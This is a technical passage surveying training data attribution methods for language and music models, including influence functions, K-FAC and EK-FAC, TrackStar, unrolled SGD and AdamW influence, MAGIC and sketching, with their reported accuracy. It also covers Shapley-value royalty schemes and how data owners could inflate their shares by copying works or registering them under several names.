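The solution that needs the least compute is to leave out the curvature. Plain gradient similarity treats H as the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the training gradient and the gradient of the output's loss. This ignores how strongly the other examples constrain each parameter. Many researchers also divide each gradient by its length to keep a few examples with huge gradients from ranking highest for every output. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and no longer estimates how much the output would change.

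K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, estimates the curvature but ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it uses the fact that the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's input and the gradient at the layer's output, and it assumes that these two vary independently. One layer of GPT-2 small connects 768 inputs to 3,072 outputs. The full curvature matrix for its 2.4 million weights would have 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC needs only a 768 by 768 table for the inputs and a 3,072 by 3,072 table for the outputs, about 10 million entries, which it fills in with one pass over the training data. EK-FAC also ignores interactions between layers, but it makes another pass to correct the strength of the curvature along the directions that K-FAC found.

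EK-FAC made influence functions possible for large language models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to apply them at that scale, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the highest-scoring texts in that work tended to share surface features with the output, although the connections became more abstract in larger models.

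Computation remains a limit. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters and processed 5.6 training sequences per second, each 512 tokens long, on four graphics processors. At that rate, the same machine would need about 44 years to process the 4 trillion tokens in the main training stage of OLMo 2 1B.

Storage is a problem too, because every training example has a gradient with one number for each parameter. TRAK, LoGRA and TrackStar compress the gradients by multiplying them by random matrices. This preserves dot products on average, but adds random error to each score. TRAK flattens the gradient, multiplies it by one large random matrix, and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. LoGRA compresses a layer's input and its output gradient separately, so the software never has to build the full gradient. If each is compressed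 to 64 numbers, the gradient for the GPT-2 layer described above shrinks from 2.4 million numbers to 4,096. Any information about an example that these 4,096 numbers don't capture can't affect its score.

TrackStar estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients of the actual text. K-FAC instead uses tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, which in theory gives a better estimate. TrackStar also mixes in gradients from the outputs under study to reduce the weight of directions that dominate all of them. The ranking for one output can therefore depend on which other outputs the analyst examines with it, which would be awkward if payments were based on the ranking.

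Liu and colleagues compared some of these methods with leave-one-out retraining. They trained three existing language models further on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, then repeated the run 50 times, each time leaving out one passage and keeping everything else the same. For each of 64 test passages, they computed the rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes in loss. The table gives the averages:

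| Model | EK-FAC | EK-FAC with compressed gradients | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The two larger models gave results close to the 0.4 that Li and colleagues found for LoRIF. The conditions were also easy, with only 16 updates and 512 passages in each run. The decline with size could be a coincidence, since there were only three models with one seed each, but there is no sign here that the methods improve as models grow.

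### A test with filtered training data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned, which correlations with retraining do not reveal. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on all the training sentences and another on only the sentences without that property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences had presumably made the difference on these items, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

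The models had the GPT-2 design, and the largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. Each grammar item was a pair of sentences, one correct and one not, and the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct one. For each item they scored a sample of about five million sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property:

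| Pattern | Correct and incorrect sentence | Items | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Negative polarity | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Binding reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

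K-FAC did best on all four patterns, but its 86 per cent for existential "there" is based on an unusual set of only 69 sentence pairs out of 1,000. The filtered model still got 91 per cent of the 1,000 pairs right, compared with 98 per cent for the full model, so it kept most of its ability to handle the pattern and few pairs were left to test.

Facts were harder. The researchers used statements that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They removed the sentences that mentioned both entities, and those that mentioned only one unless that entity was very common. This lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points on the facts that the text supported, and by 3.2 points for a second model trained on Wikipedia. That left 52 facts to test for the first model and 261 for the second. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities in the first corpus, and at most 26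 per cent in Wikipedia, with TrackStar doing best. These figures are still far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up about 1 per cent of each corpus.

For comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and doesn't use the model. BM25 found sentences with reflexives every time, matched the best attribution method on question word order, and did worse on everything else. Its perfect score on reflexives is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers had also identified those sentences by their words. Even so, a developer looking for the training sentences with "himself" would have done better with BM25 than with K-FAC.

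The rankings also depended on comparing the correct sentence with an incorrect one. For reflexives and negative polarity, scoring the correct sentence alone found far fewer of the right training sentences.

In the Wikipedia experiment, 66 per cent of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten named only one of the two entities, and 19 per cent named both. In another count, 22 per cent were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to the division by gradient length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

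But a sentence that lacks the full pattern may still have taught the model something. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, yet it links "boy" with a masculine word, which could help a model choose "himself" over "herself". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the top-ranked sentences without the full pattern contained such partial cues. Retraining experiments support the idea that these cues matter. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removing the most influential sentences outside the target patterns lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Earlier researchers studying facts removed every sentence that named both entities, but this only partly stopped models from learning the facts. For example, a model trained on far more mentions of "Paris" than "Lyon" may favour Paris as the answer to any question about a French city.

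Nobody has yet retrained Sindlinger's models without the partial cues, so it is unclear how many of these sentences were real causes and how many just had similar wording. If most were real causes, a scheme that paid people according to influence would divide the money for "Paris is the capital of France" among thousands of people who had merely mentioned Paris, and the person who stated the fact would get very little.

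### Format, repetition and decoys

Surface features can also dominate the scores in fine-tuning data. Kim and colleagues found the alignment by answer format in all eight models they tested, across four model families, and at every stage of training they checked, from early pretraining onward.

They then looked at examples that other researchers had selected with LESS, which uses gradient similarity to choose fine-tuning data for a particular test. LESS had picked 5 per cent of a pool of 270,000 examples for each test. For a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For a test that calls for step-by-step reasoning, worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common. This may not be a mistake, because training on examples in the right format often does improve test scores, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. An annotator whose example taught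 a model to reply with one letter did affect the reply, though not which letter it was. The researchers compared gradients without curvature correction, so K-FAC might be less sensitive to format.

Yu and colleagues taught a language model invented facts and varied how many documents stated each fact. They measured recall, the fraction of a fact's N source documents that a method placed among its top N. When the number of sources rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The researchers then added decoys, documents with the same format as the test question but on an unrelated topic. These reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 did well throughout because each invented fact had a distinctive name that a word search could find.

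Some of the decline under repetition may be accurate. When 50 documents teach the same fact, each should score low because removing one changes little, as with the 201 folk recordings. But an irrelevant document should still score lower, and often it didn't. Much of this failure came from two fixable design choices discussed earlier, the usual loss function and averaging over all tokens.

BM25 also beat TrackStar in an experiment by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and had it generate 25 sentences. For each sentence, they gave the model one extra update on the ten passages a method ranked highest, and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. The average change was 57 per cent with BM25's passages, 8.9 per cent with TrackStar's and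 8.8 per cent with random ones.

This test favours resemblance, because an extra update on a similarly worded passage will change a sentence's probability even if the original training never depended on that passage. Berdoz and colleagues also left out TrackStar's adjustment for directions that the outputs share. Their own method works in reverse. It briefly trains the finished model towards and away from the generated text, then checks which training passages the model predicts differently. When they retrained models from scratch without the top-ranked passages, removing their method's choices raised the loss more than removing BM25's or TrackStar's, but they could do this for only four generated texts.

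### Whether the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, using a thousand training documents for each. Some of the methods compare gradients, with or without a Hessian. Others compare the model's internal states, numerical summaries from a separate text model, or just the words. Methods that use different kinds of information ranked the documents very differently. Even gradient similarity and the Hessian-based score, which differ mainly in the correction for curvature, had little rank correlation. Agreement between the methods would have made their individual weaknesses less worrying.

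The methods looked more alike in another test. Schoenegger and Roth used two documents' scores under one method to predict which document another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods that use the same kind of information. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such methods can replace each other when a developer only needs to choose between examples. But they fitted the prediction rule separately for each output, and the rule could reverse the order. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would therefore also pass, so the test doesn't show that both methods would put the same contributor first.

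Scores can also depend on how a single method is computed. Sindlinger and colleagues tried three memory-saving ways to apply K-FAC and EK-FAC. Two compress the gradients, either during or after the correction for curvature, and their scores had rank correlations of at least 0.90 with each other. The third simplifies the outputs' gradients, as Grosse and colleagues had done, and its correlations with the other two ranged from 0.20 to 0.75. Switching from K-FAC to EK-FAC hardly changed the scores. These figures come from only 16 sentence pairs for each grammatical pattern, but they suggest that a report of EK-FAC scores is incomplete without details of how they were computed.

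Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could try several methods and publish only the result that supports their claim. A developer and a rightsholder could each apply a published method to "Grey Ferry", get different lists of influential recordings, and have no way to settle the dispute without retraining the model.

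## Following an example through the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, so they give "Salt Road" the same score whether the developer trained on it in the first hour or the last. Unrolling uses the record of the whole run. Researchers work out how far an example moved the parameters at the update that used it, then follow that movement through every later update. On small models and short fine-tuning runs, the best unrolling methods predict the results of retraining far better than influence functions do. But they require records that only the developer has, and they lose accuracy over long runs with a high learning rate, such as pretraining.

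### How a nudge travels

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, developed the method for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest rule for updating the parameters. They compared the real run with an imaginary one that has the same starting weights and the same batches but skips one example, z:

1. Until update s, which uses z, the two runs are identical.
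2. At update s, the imaginary run lacks z's part of the step, (η_s/B) ∇loss(z; θ_s), where B is the number of examples in the batch. This opens a small gap between the two sets of parameters.
3. At every later update t, both runs use the same batch but start from slightly different parameters. Their gradients differ by about H_t times the gap, where H_t is the Hessian of that batch's loss. The update therefore multiplies the gap by A_t = I − η_t H_t, where I is the identity matrix.
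4. After the last update, T, the gradient of the output converts the remaining gap into a change in the output.

When log-likelihood stands for the output, the result is a formula called SGD-influence:

effect(z) ≈ ∇loss(output)ᵀ × A_T × … × A_(s+1) × (η_s/B) ∇loss(z; θ_s)

The term on the far right is the change that z made to the parameters. The A factors show how later training altered that change, and the term on the far left measures how much the output depends on what remains. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. In a direction where the curvature is 1, each update multiplies the change by 0.9, so only half a per cent is left after 50 updates. If the curvature is 0.01, 95 per cent is left. If the loss curves downward, with a curvature of −1, the change grows 117-fold.

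Training on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why the order matters. The parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and each step uses one number. In the order 10, 1, 2, 3, the parameter moves to 5, 3, 2.5 and finally 2.75. Without the 10 it ends at 2.125, so the effect of the 10 is 0.625. The unrolled formula gives the same answer by halving the 10's initial nudge of 5 three times. If the 10 comes last, the run ends at 6.06 instead of 2.125, and the effect is 3.94, more than six times as large. An influence function gives 1.5 in both cases. The unrolled formula is exact here only because the curvature never changes. It is an approximation for a neural network, where the curvature does change.

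Hara and colleagues' program works backward from the output, so one pass through the record scores every training example for that output. But the record has to include the parameters at every update, which makes it very large. For the second training stage of OLMo 2 1B, it would take up about 95 terabytes, at 4 bytes for each of a billion parameters.

If training uses an example several times, the program adds up the effects of each use. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) tested a faster version of the method by removing examples either from the last pass over the data or from every pass. The estimates had a high rank correlation with the results of retraining. Influence functions gave the same scores for both kinds of removal.

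### TracIn and SOURCE

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) simplified the calculation by leaving out all the A factors. For each update that used an example, its method, TracIn, multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the example's gradient and the output's gradient at that moment. The score is the sum of these products.

In the run on 10, 1, 2 and 3, TracIn gives the 10 a score of 5, because the parameter moved that far when the program used it. Later updates undid most of that movement, so removing the 10 lowers the final value by only 0.625. The four TracIn scores (5, −2, −0.5 and 0.25) add up to 2.75, the parameter's net movement, whereas the four removal effects add up to only 0.125. TracIn scores divide up the path the training took and don't measure where it would have ended without one of the examples, although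 they can look like shares of the result.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) adds that this neat division requires plain SGD on one example at a time, which is too slow for real training. In practice, researchers also compute the gradients at only a few saved checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns can make the scores less accurate.

Bae and colleagues kept the later updates but averaged them. Their method, SOURCE, splits the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each, so a short formula can replace the long product. They needed six checkpoints, whereas full unrolling needs one for every update. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that SOURCE also treats the gradients and curvature as independent of each other within a segment.

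A segment can be a whole training stage, so SOURCE can estimate how a pretraining document affected a fine-tuned model. Influence functions work poorly here because they assume the final parameters are the best fit to all the data, while fine-tuning often makes a model worse at predicting its pretraining text. When Bae and colleagues retrained models without groups of examples, SOURCE predicted the results better than influence functions did, especially if training had stopped early or had several stages. Because of the averaging, SOURCE's scores describe the average effect across such training runs rather than the effect in one particular run.

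### Matching the formula to the optimizer

Developers train nearly all current language models with AdamW, not plain SGD. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the next step. Each example changes these averages, so it keeps affecting updates after its own.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divided the error in unrolled estimates into three sources: mismatch between the formula and the real training procedure, the straight-line approximation, and rounding and other computational noise. The noise was small. The most damaging mismatch was using SGD formulas on models trained with AdamW.

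They derived a formula for AdamW, called AdamW-influence, which follows the change in the parameters and in both averages from one update to the next. It takes about three times as much computation as SGD-influence. To test it, they removed one example from one update, reran the rest of the training unchanged, and measured the effect on new examples. They did this for 200 training examples with each image classifier and 50 with each language model. The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and measured effects at the lowest and highest learning rates in their main comparison:

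| Model and training | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
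| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

AdamW-influence did better in every row, but the differences between rows matter just as much. A correlation of 0.84 would give a useful ranking of contributors, while 0.09 is barely better than a random order. At a learning rate of 0.01, the simple network's correlation fell to 0.04.

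The Llama figures also come from very light training. The run had only 64 updates, and according to the settings that Deng and colleagues report, the learning rate was still rising to its planned value when the run ended. To save memory, they tracked only small random subsets of the language models' parameters and averaged the scores over ten subsets, which probably makes the scores somewhat less accurate.

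Training the simple network with plain SGD instead reversed the advantage. At a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.71 and AdamW-influence only 0.05. An outside expert who guessed the optimizer wrong could therefore produce a nearly random ranking without knowing it.

### Why long runs and large steps add error

The A factors in the formula come from the original run. Without the example, the parameters would have been slightly different at each update, and the loss has a different curvature there. A larger learning rate takes each step further beyond the region where the straight-line approximation is accurate. Every later update carries the old errors forward and adds a new one.

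Deng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With GPT-2 at the highest learning rate, doubling the number of training passages lengthened the run from 48 updates to 96 and cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. At the lowest rate, the correlation fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. For the digit classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples from the last few updates almost perfectly at all three learning rates. Hara and colleagues had already proved an upper limit on the error for neural networks, and this limit grows exponentially with the square root of the number of updates.

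So the estimates are most reliable for a small amount of late fine-tuning, but most works by writers and musicians go into the model during pretraining. The effect of a small change may grow during pretraining, as Speck and Shepard found when they replaced a single row of text.

Deng and colleagues also found a way to predict, without retraining, which scores are unreliable. They estimated the error added at each update from quantities the program already tracks. For the digit classifiers, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the predicted parameters. A developer could use it to flag doubtful scores, though nobody has tested it on a language model.

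### Exact derivatives with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the exact derivative of an output with respect to each example's weight. It uses the real optimizer and all the parameters that training changed, and it doesn't approximate the curvature. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this without storing every state of the run. If the run is deterministic, meaning that the same seed and data order always produce the same weights, the program can save a few checkpoints and recreate any other state by rerunning training from the nearest earlier one. For a run of 1,000 updates, it could keep about 30 states at a time and repeat the training about three extra times.

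Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed. On CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the photographs removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, the correlation was 0.97 after fine-tuning on instructions, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss correctly, which rank correlation doesn't measure.

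These are the best results any attribution method has achieved against retraining, but they cover a narrow set of conditions. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 photographs, so a high score is weak evidence that the estimate for any single photograph is accurate. The effect of removing a random subset is also easy to predict. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects that these tests may miss the cases people care about most, such as the removal of many closely related examples. For the 201 folk recordings, MAGIC would add up 201 tiny effects and miss the large effect of removing them all. Exact derivatives don't help with this, because the straight line drawn from them is still an approximation. MAGIC's estimates also became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20 per cent.

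The language-model tests covered only fine-tuning. For Gemma-2B, the researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, so the tests did not measure the influence of documents in Gemma's pretraining data.

MAGIC also requires a smooth training run, meaning that doubling a small increase in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often isn't smooth and can even give infinite derivatives. They made training smoother for image classifiers by widening the network, moving its normalization layers and scaling down its final outputs, which slightly reduced accuracy. A developer would have to make such choices before training, so MAGIC may not work on models that companies have already released. Ilyas and Engstrom's simpler fix is to train normally for a few hundred updates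 and start tracing from there, but then anyone whose work appeared only in those updates gets no score.

Finally, each output needs its own pass back through the run, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That might be acceptable in a dispute over one song from a fine-tuned model, but a service that generates millions of songs couldn't do it for each of them.

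### Tracing many outputs at once

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to trace large numbers of outputs. Differentiation is linear, so a single backward pass can trace a weighted mixture of many outputs as easily as one output. The method runs a backward pass for each of a limited number of mixtures, then uses the results to estimate scores for all the individual outputs. Each backward pass needs an additional forward pass, but the total computation depends on the number of mixtures, not the number of outputs.

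The saving comes with a large loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues attributed 500 outputs from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 500 from a small language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table gives the linear datamodeling score with 1 per cent of the training data removed:

| Backward passes for 500 outputs | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
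| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the passes, the method scores less than two fifths as high as MAGIC. That still beats using all 50 passes on 50 of the outputs and inferring the rest, which scored 0.22 and 0.27. The language-model results again leave out pretraining, which took 14,000 updates, compared with 256 for fine-tuning, and used a learning rate 120 times as high.

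The choice of mixtures also affects which outputs get accurate scores. One version of the method minimizes the total error over all outputs. With 500 passes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 outputs, its total error was 0.45 per cent, but the average error for an individual output was 45 per cent. Some outputs are far more sensitive to the training data than others, and the most sensitive quarter dominated the total. The version in the table weights every output equally, so its total error is higher but its accuracy is more even across outputs.

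Gunn proposes doing the heavy computation during training, before anyone knows which outputs will matter. The program records how the model's parameters would respond if the weights of all the training examples changed together in a random direction, and repeats this for many directions. It records the curvature of the response as well as the slope, so the method doesn't have to assume that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. Someone could later choose any output and a small set of works, such as one artist's recordings, and quickly estimate how probable that output would have been if the model had been trained without those works.

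Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the response is stable, meaning that its higher-order terms shrink fast enough. The computation needed grows with the inverse square of the error. Ignoring smaller factors, an error of 0.1 requires about 100 times the computation of ordinary training, and an error of 0.01 requires about 10,000 times. Gunn has checked the stability condition only on microgpt, a minimal language model.

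### When models generate their own training data

All these methods hold the rest of the training data fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote itself. Without one early example, it would have written different answers and so would have trained on different data.

In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) distinguishes two questions that are the same when the dataset is fixed. The first, replay, is what the final model would have been if it had not learned from the example but had trained on the same later data. The second, intervention, is what it would have been if it had not learned from the example and had then generated new data to train on. Suppose an annotator gives a dull waltz a low mark early in training. The music model then tries other styles, happens to add an accordion, and gets a high reward. Replay keeps the accordion waltz in the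 data, so the annotator gets almost no credit for it. But without the low mark, the model might never have tried an accordion, so the annotator's real effect could be large.

Rege proves that the effect measured by replay and the true effect can have opposite signs, even in a problem with just two options and two rounds. More detailed records of the run don't always help. Two training environments can give identical replay results for every possible sequence of later data and still differ in the true effect, because replay doesn't show how the data would have changed.

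A researcher can recover the true effect if the model influences later data only through its own choices and the probability of each choice is known. The researcher reweights the recorded data by how likely the altered model would have been to make the same choices, relative to the original model. Reinforcement learning with fixed prompts and a fixed scoring program could meet this condition, since a language model's token probabilities are known. But the weight is a product of one ratio for every choice, and over a long run it could vary so much that a single record would be nearly useless. The condition fails if the model also affects, in some unknown way, which prompts people send. Replay approximates the true effect well when the learning rate is small and the model keeps some chance of trying every option. Halving the learning rate then cuts the gap between replay's estimate and the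 true effect to about a quarter.

The same problem arises when a developer trains one model on another model's output. Suppose a company trains a music model on "Salt Road" and uses it to generate ten thousand waltzes, and a second company trains its own model on those waltzes. Unrolling the second model's run leads back only to the synthetic waltzes. Tracing those waltzes back to Lind would require the first company's training record and an estimate of which waltzes its model would have generated without her recording. If the first company kept no such record, the list of influential recordings for a song from the second model would contain only synthetic waltzes.

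## Turning effects into shares

Even exact leave-one-out effects are not shares of an output. For the model trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the exact effects are −1, −0.67, −0.33 and +2. Like the influence estimates, they add up to zero, although the output is 4. Each effect is the mean of all four numbers minus the mean of the other three, and these differences always cancel out.

In a generative model, the effects can add up to too little, as with the 201 folk recordings, or too much. Suppose two works contain the same phrase, and a model trained on neither would almost never write it. If either work is enough to give the phrase a probability of 0.9, each has an effect of 0. If it takes both works to reach that probability, each has an effect of 0.9, and the two effects add up to 1.8.

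Effects do add up across the parts of an output. Deng, Jiang and colleagues prove this in *Computational Copyright* (2023) for models that generate music one event at a time. A recording's effect on a song's log-likelihood is the sum of its effects on the song's events, so Marta Lind could add her effect on the chorus of "Grey Ferry" to her effect on the verse.

### The Shapley value

Many proposals for dividing credit use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. Contributors join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the result changes when they join. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible joining orders.

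When either of the two works is enough, the one added first raises the probability from 0 to 0.9 and the other has no effect. Each is added first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.45. When the model needs both, the one added last raises the probability by the full 0.9, and each again has a value of 0.45.

In general, let v(S) be the outcome for a model trained only on the contributions in group S. With n contributors, the Shapley value of contributor i is

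φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the group's size. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Null player: a contributor who changes nothing in any group gets zero.
- Symmetry: two contributors who make the same difference to every group get the same value.
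- Linearity: the values for two outcomes added together are the sums of the values for each.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole outcome, measured from a starting point of zero.

The values can be used as shares because they add up to the total effect, a property called efficiency. Linearity lets a platform add up an owner's values over a month of songs. By symmetry, if any one of the 201 folk recordings were enough to teach the model the melody, each would get 1/201 of the credit.

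But the two works get 0.45 each whether the model needs only one of them or both. If it needs only one, removing a work leaves the phrase as likely as before, and if it needs both, removing a work makes the phrase vanish. The effect of a removal therefore can't be worked out from the share alone. The values also depend on models that nobody would release. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight, so models trained on a tenth of the contributions count as much as models trained on nearly all of them.

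### Choices the axioms leave open

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) argues that this uniqueness "eliminates the uncertainty and ambiguity" about which attribution framework to use. That holds only once someone has decided who the contributors are, what v measures and what its baseline is.

The baseline, which is the model's output before training, can decide whether a contribution counts as a help or a hindrance. Suppose a model trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 outputs their average, 4. If the baseline is 0, the Shapley values divide that 4 into −0.83, −0.22, 0.39 and 4.67. If the baseline is 2, the values must add up to 2 instead, so each falls by 0.5. The value of the 3 changes from 0.39 to −0.11, although the data and the trained model are the same.

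Language models have no obvious baseline. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, note that these models need a lot of data to produce meaningful results, but the Shapley value also requires an outcome for very small groups. They argue that a model trained on too little data would perform much like the baseline whatever that data was, so they suggest setting a minimum size, which is another number someone has to choose.

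Negative values are awkward too. With a baseline of 0, the owner of the 10 gets 117 per cent of the output and the owner of the 1 owes money. A payment scheme would probably set the negative values to zero and rescale the others, leaving 92 per cent for the 10 and 8 per cent for the 3. These shares add up to one, but they are no longer Shapley values, so the axioms don't justify them.

The choice of outcome can matter even more. Suppose a chorus has a probability of 0.001 without Lind's or Bell's recording, 0.1 with Lind's alone, 0.001 with Bell's alone and 0.9 with both. Dividing the increase in probability gives Lind 56 per cent. Dividing the increase in log-likelihood gives her 84 per cent, because the hundredfold rise from 0.001 to 0.1 is larger on that scale than the ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

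Shapley values may also depend on how the developer trains the model. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares values estimated by retraining the same network on subsets of the same data with two optimizers, SGD and Adam. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.06. Values for single examples vary a good deal between runs, so some of the disagreement could be noise, and the result is weak evidence about how much the optimizer alone matters.

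### Copies and shell companies

Shapley values also depend on how many pieces the data comes in. If the owner of one of the two identical works uploads a second copy, the phrase's probability stays at 0.9. Any one of the three copies is enough to produce that probability, so each has a value of 0.3. The owner of two copies now receives 0.6 instead of 0.45, and the other owner's share falls from 0.45 to 0.3.

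Han, Wooldridge and colleagues proved that a contributor never loses by making a copy if contributions have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. In their example, a contributor adds 3 on average when joining first, 2 when joining second and 1 when joining last, so its Shapley value is 2. With one copy, the original and the copy together receive 7/3, because in any joining order only the earlier of the two adds anything, and it tends to join sooner than a single work would. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same result in a small experiment where two parties pooled images of handwritten digits. As one party added replicas of its data, its combined value rose and the honest party's fell.

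Copying reduces an owner's share when the model needs both works. If Lind duplicates hers, one of her copies has usually been added before the other owner's work, which then completes the pair. The other owner's value rises to 0.6, and Lind's two copies get 0.3 in total.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues also examined the Banzhaf value, which averages a contributor's effect over all groups with equal weight but does not satisfy the efficiency axiom. With three identical works, each has a Banzhaf value of 0.225. The owner of two gets 0.45, the same as before copying, so the copy brings no profit. But the three values add up to only 0.675. If a platform scales them up to pay out all the money, the owner of two gets two thirds, as with the Shapley value.

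An owner can increase its share without copying anything. Suppose one company holds two of three identical recordings and a rival holds the third. If each owner counts as one contributor, each gets 0.45. If the company registers its recordings under two names, it gets 0.6. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They prove that it increases the owner's share on average when the gain from extra data shrinks quickly at first and more slowly later.

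To fix this, they calculate a value for every item and add up the values of each owner's items. They show that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of the four axioms and also keeps a group's value the same however the other owners divide their data. The company then gets 0.6 no matter how many names it uses. But owners can still increase their share by adding real copies of their items, and someone has to decide what counts as an item. An album could be one item, twelve songs or several hundred ten-second segments.

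### A royalty based on Shapley values

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, developed a royalty from the Shapley value. The contributors are copyright owners, and the outcome is how much more probable their works make the generated output than a baseline model does, for example one trained only on public-domain material:

v(S) = log [p_S(output | prompt) / p_baseline(output | prompt)]

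An owner's royalty share is their Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' values, with negative values set to zero. Both probabilities are conditional on the same prompt, so the person who wrote the prompt gets no share.

The researchers tested the scheme on image generators that they fine-tuned on various combinations of works from four painters or four brands. The largest share went to the painter or brand whose style the image resembled. The shares cover only what fine-tuning added, because the researchers started from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a huge web collection that very probably already included famous paintings.

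They also generated logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among the four brands. The four brands' shares were nearly equal, which the researchers regard as a success because no owner received a disproportionate payment. But each brand would collect about a quarter of the royalty for a logo that had no direct connection with its images, because dividing by the total pays out the whole royalty however little the owners contributed together.

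The log-likelihood is also a substitute for revenue, because nobody knows what a model trained on half of the owners' works would have earned. Wang, Deng and colleagues concede that the efficiency axiom "loses meaning" when only the ratios between the values matter, and that an owner could manipulate the shares by copying data.

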